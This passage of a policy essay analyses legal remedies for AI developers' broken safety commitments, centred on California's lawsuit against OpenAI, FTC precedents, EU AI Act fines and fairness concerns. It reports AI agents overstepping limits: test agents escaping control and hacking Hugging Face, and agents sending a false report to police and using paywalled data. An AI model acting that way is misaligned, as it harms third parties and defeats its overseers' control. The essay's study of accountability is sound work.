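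A court order may matter more to OpenAI than the fines. If it required independent monitoring of test agents, OpenAI would have a legal duty that its competitors lack. Intentionally breaking an order under the Unfair Competition Law carries a penalty of up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing breach counts as a separate violation. Imposing a stricter duty on one company resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, but here a court must first find a violation, or the company must agree to settle.

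The state may have used the older Unfair Competition Law partly because it could lead to such an order. SB 53 provides for fines, while the older law gives a court broad power to change what a company does. The older law also covers OpenAI's public statements without requiring the state to decide which of the company's frameworks was the legally binding one.

#### OpenAI's response

OpenAI said the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had found. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the company called its response to the July attack "extensive and transparent" and promised to keep working with the Attorney General. It told the Associated Press that it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. In September it had published a framework for disclosing incidents, in which it promised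 to lean towards transparency even when it was unsure how significant an incident was.

The state gives a very different account of OpenAI's cooperation. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. A court can compare the documents California requested with those OpenAI provided, but nobody could make that comparison from a published commitment record.

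Similar incidents at other developers may help OpenAI argue that its testing was not unusually careless. They are less useful against the claim of deception, because a company that falsely assured the public its agents were under constant oversight would have misled people even if every laboratory struggled to contain its agents.

#### Other states

Florida had already sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, alleging that they concealed serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressed internal warnings. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the suit has ten counts and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure. A bipartisan group of eight states sued in October over harm to the chatbot's users. Those cases concern a finished product more than the company's internal experiments, but they also test whether a company's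 statements about safety can make it liable.

After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that its actions may have broken state and federal consumer protection and data privacy laws (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). If several states sue over a single assurance, OpenAI could face different penalties in each.

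### Federal deception law and the White House Accord

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices anywhere in the United States. It has to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and was material, meaning it could affect their decisions.

The FTC's case against Facebook shows how a broken promise can lead to stricter treatment. In 2011 the agency accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private, then repeatedly sharing it or making it public. Under a settlement that became final in 2012, Facebook had to stop misleading users and accept independent privacy assessments every two years for 20 years. The FTC later accused it of breaking that settlement, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and create a privacy committee on its board.

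The original settlement imposed no fine. It replaced a public assurance with a legal order and outside checks, and the large penalty came only after an alleged breach of that order. An FTC case against an AI developer could do the same without changing the capability level at which anyone's duties begin.

Safety promises may be harder cases than privacy promises. People decide whether to post photographs partly based on who can see them. It is less clear that someone would cancel a ChatGPT subscription because OpenAI monitored its test agents poorly, though a hospital that connected its systems to the company's agents might. The people most at risk may also not be customers, as happened with Hugging Face.

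The White House Accord has no penalties, but signatories' statements about it could still have legal consequences. If Larkfield signed it and announced that it had hired an independent auditor when it hadn't, the FTC could treat the announcement as deceptive. But Larkfield might not have made a false statement if it only missed the board review that signatories said they would "aim" to have. The Cato Institute's argument for the Accord, that existing law will hold companies to it, therefore holds only for promises specific enough to be false.

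### Commitments under European and other state laws

When the European Commission sets a fine for a provider of general-purpose models under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, it must consider any voluntary commitments the provider made under a code of practice, as well as how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted and what would be proportionate. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026, and they can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

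Article 101 of the EU AI Act does not specify whether commitments made in a code of practice should raise or lower a fine. The Commission's 2025 guidelines for providers describe them as a possible mitigating factor. So a company that signed the Code of Practice and tried to follow it may pay less, while one that signed and ignored it would have little claim to the reduction. In a hypothetical case where both broke the same legal duty and the ordinary fine was €40 million, the first might pay €30 million and the second the full amount. Their conduct under the voluntary code affects the fine only because they also broke a binding rule.

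Under the guidelines, companies that don't sign the Code may also get more requests for information from the Commission, because it knows less about how they comply.

Article 93 gives the Commission a more direct way to turn a promise into a duty. If the Commission has serious concerns about the risk from a model, it can begin talks with the developer. If the developer then offers safety measures, the Commission can make that offer binding. The duty applies to one company, but it arises from concerns about the model's risk rather than from a history of broken promises.

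New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only a previous violation of the Act triggers the higher maximum, so a developer that had broken its White House promises would still face the lower one for its first violation of the Act.

Illinois's S.B. 315 requires outside audits of every developer it covers, regardless of the developer's record. Reuters reports that some members of Congress have proposed similar independent security audits for developers of the most powerful models.

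### Is there a lower threshold for developers with bad records?

None of these laws appears to let regulators apply a lower threshold of computing power, revenue or capability to a developer because it broke a promise. Even when the EU's AI Office decides whether a smaller model poses systemic risk, it uses criteria about the model, such as its abilities, training data and number of users, not the developer's record.

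OpenAI has a binding safety agreement that other developers don't. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Bonta signed it in 2025 when he cleared the company's restructuring. It requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. The committee can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. This is unusually close to a company-specific threshold, but the agreement came from the restructuring, not a broken commitment. The committee also belongs to OpenAI, so the state has not set the limit itself.

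Securities law contains a better precedent. American companies normally have to register securities with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling them, but Rule 506 lets them raise money privately without registering. Since 2013, the rule has barred a company from using this exemption if the company, or certain people connected with it, has a relevant conviction, court order or regulatory sanction, usually from the previous five or ten years. Unless the SEC waives the ban or another exemption applies, the company has to register an offering that a competitor could make without registering.

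An AI law could similarly exempt developers of models below 10^25 operations from the four heavier European duties unless a court had found a serious safety violation in the previous five years. Larkfield's model of 6 × 10^24 operations would be exempt if Larkfield had only broken its own promises. If a court had found that Larkfield lied about testing its models, the company would owe the duties for the smaller model too.

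This gives supporters of lower thresholds a more defensible version of their proposal, one that relies on a court's findings, ends after a fixed period and allows for a waiver. Under this version, a poor grade from an outside group would not justify a lower threshold. Critics could also still object that a missed test is weak evidence of how dangerous the next model will be.

### Would it be fair?

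#### Notice

Before a company makes a promise, it should be able to find out the consequences of breaking it. SB 53 mostly meets this condition, because developers now publish their frameworks knowing that they must follow them. The companies that made the White House commitments in 2023 had no warning of special AI penalties, but they did know that consumer protection law applied to their public statements. It is therefore fairer to sue them for misleading statements than to create a new penalty for breaking those commitments.

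Ambiguous promises are harder to judge. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, because that party could have been clearer. When a law that imposes a punishment is unclear, they tend to interpret it in favour of the accused. A safety framework under SB 53 has features of both, because the company wrote it but the state can fine the company for breaking it.

In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first approach would favour OpenAI's critics and the second might favour OpenAI. As a reasonable compromise, a regulator could use the stricter reading to decide what a company must do next, and fine it only if the wording was clear when it acted. The regulator could then require the disputed safeguards for OpenAI's next model without punishing the company for how it interpreted the wording for GPT-5.3-Codex.

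#### Proportionality

Penalties should depend on how serious a breach was. SB 53 scales them by severity, and Article 101 requires the Commission to consider proportionality. If OpenAI did assess loss of control and only left out the tier, a small fine would be enough. Releasing a model without any assessment would deserve a much larger one.

American constitutional law also limits how past conduct can increase a punishment. In 2003 the US Supreme Court overturned $145 million in punitive damages against the insurer State Farm. The Utah courts had punished the company partly for conduct in other states that had little to do with the plaintiffs' case. The Court accepted that repeat offenders may deserve harsher punishment, but it required the earlier misconduct to resemble the current violation.

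The case concerned damages in a private lawsuit, so it does not directly control a regulator's fines. It is still a sensible guide to using commitment records. If Larkfield had previously cut short its outside tests, that would be relevant to another testing violation. A late report on watermarking would be a poor reason to increase a fine for weak security.

#### The right to contest

Courts let a company challenge evidence, question witnesses and appeal. Article 101 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to send a developer its preliminary findings and hear its response before imposing a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Groups that grade developers don't have to offer comparable protection.

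The disadvantage is delay, since a lawsuit may take years while developers release new models every few months. A regulator could deal with this by separating temporary checks from penalties. After a credible accusation, it might inspect Larkfield's test environment immediately but wait for a full hearing before imposing a fine. An unnecessary inspection takes up the company's time, but it is easier to remedy than a mistaken public finding that the company broke the law.

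#### Selective enforcement

OpenAI's claim that California has singled it out has some factual support. Four days before the state sued, several non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent of xAI, under the same Unfair Competition Law. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) describes a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police and another agent's use of paywalled vote data in Georgia. News headlines cited in the complaint attribute both incidents to Anthropic's models.

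The non-profits' lawsuit does not fully resolve the objection, because private plaintiffs, unlike the Attorney General, have to show that they lost money or property. If the non-profits' case fails for that reason, OpenAI could be the only company to face a ruling on its conduct.

American courts seldom accept selective enforcement as a defence. A company generally has to show that the government left others in the same position alone and had an improper motive for doing so. California can cite OpenAI's more than 80 losses of control and its alleged failure to answer the subpoena as reasons to start with that company, but nobody has comparable figures for every competitor. The California Attorney General's office has said that it is monitoring the wider industry (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

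Enforcement can also be too lenient. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). According to budget projections, that money is helping turn the state's deficit into a surplus. A state that depends on a few companies may hesitate to sue them, and its choice of whom to sue may depend on more than the companies' conduct.

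Published criteria, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's table, would help with both problems. An attorney general could announce which facts make an investigation more likely, such as how severe an incident was, how quickly the company reported it, and whether it answered requests for documents. He would still have discretion, but if he sued Larkfield and ignored a rival that did worse on those criteria, anyone could ask him why.
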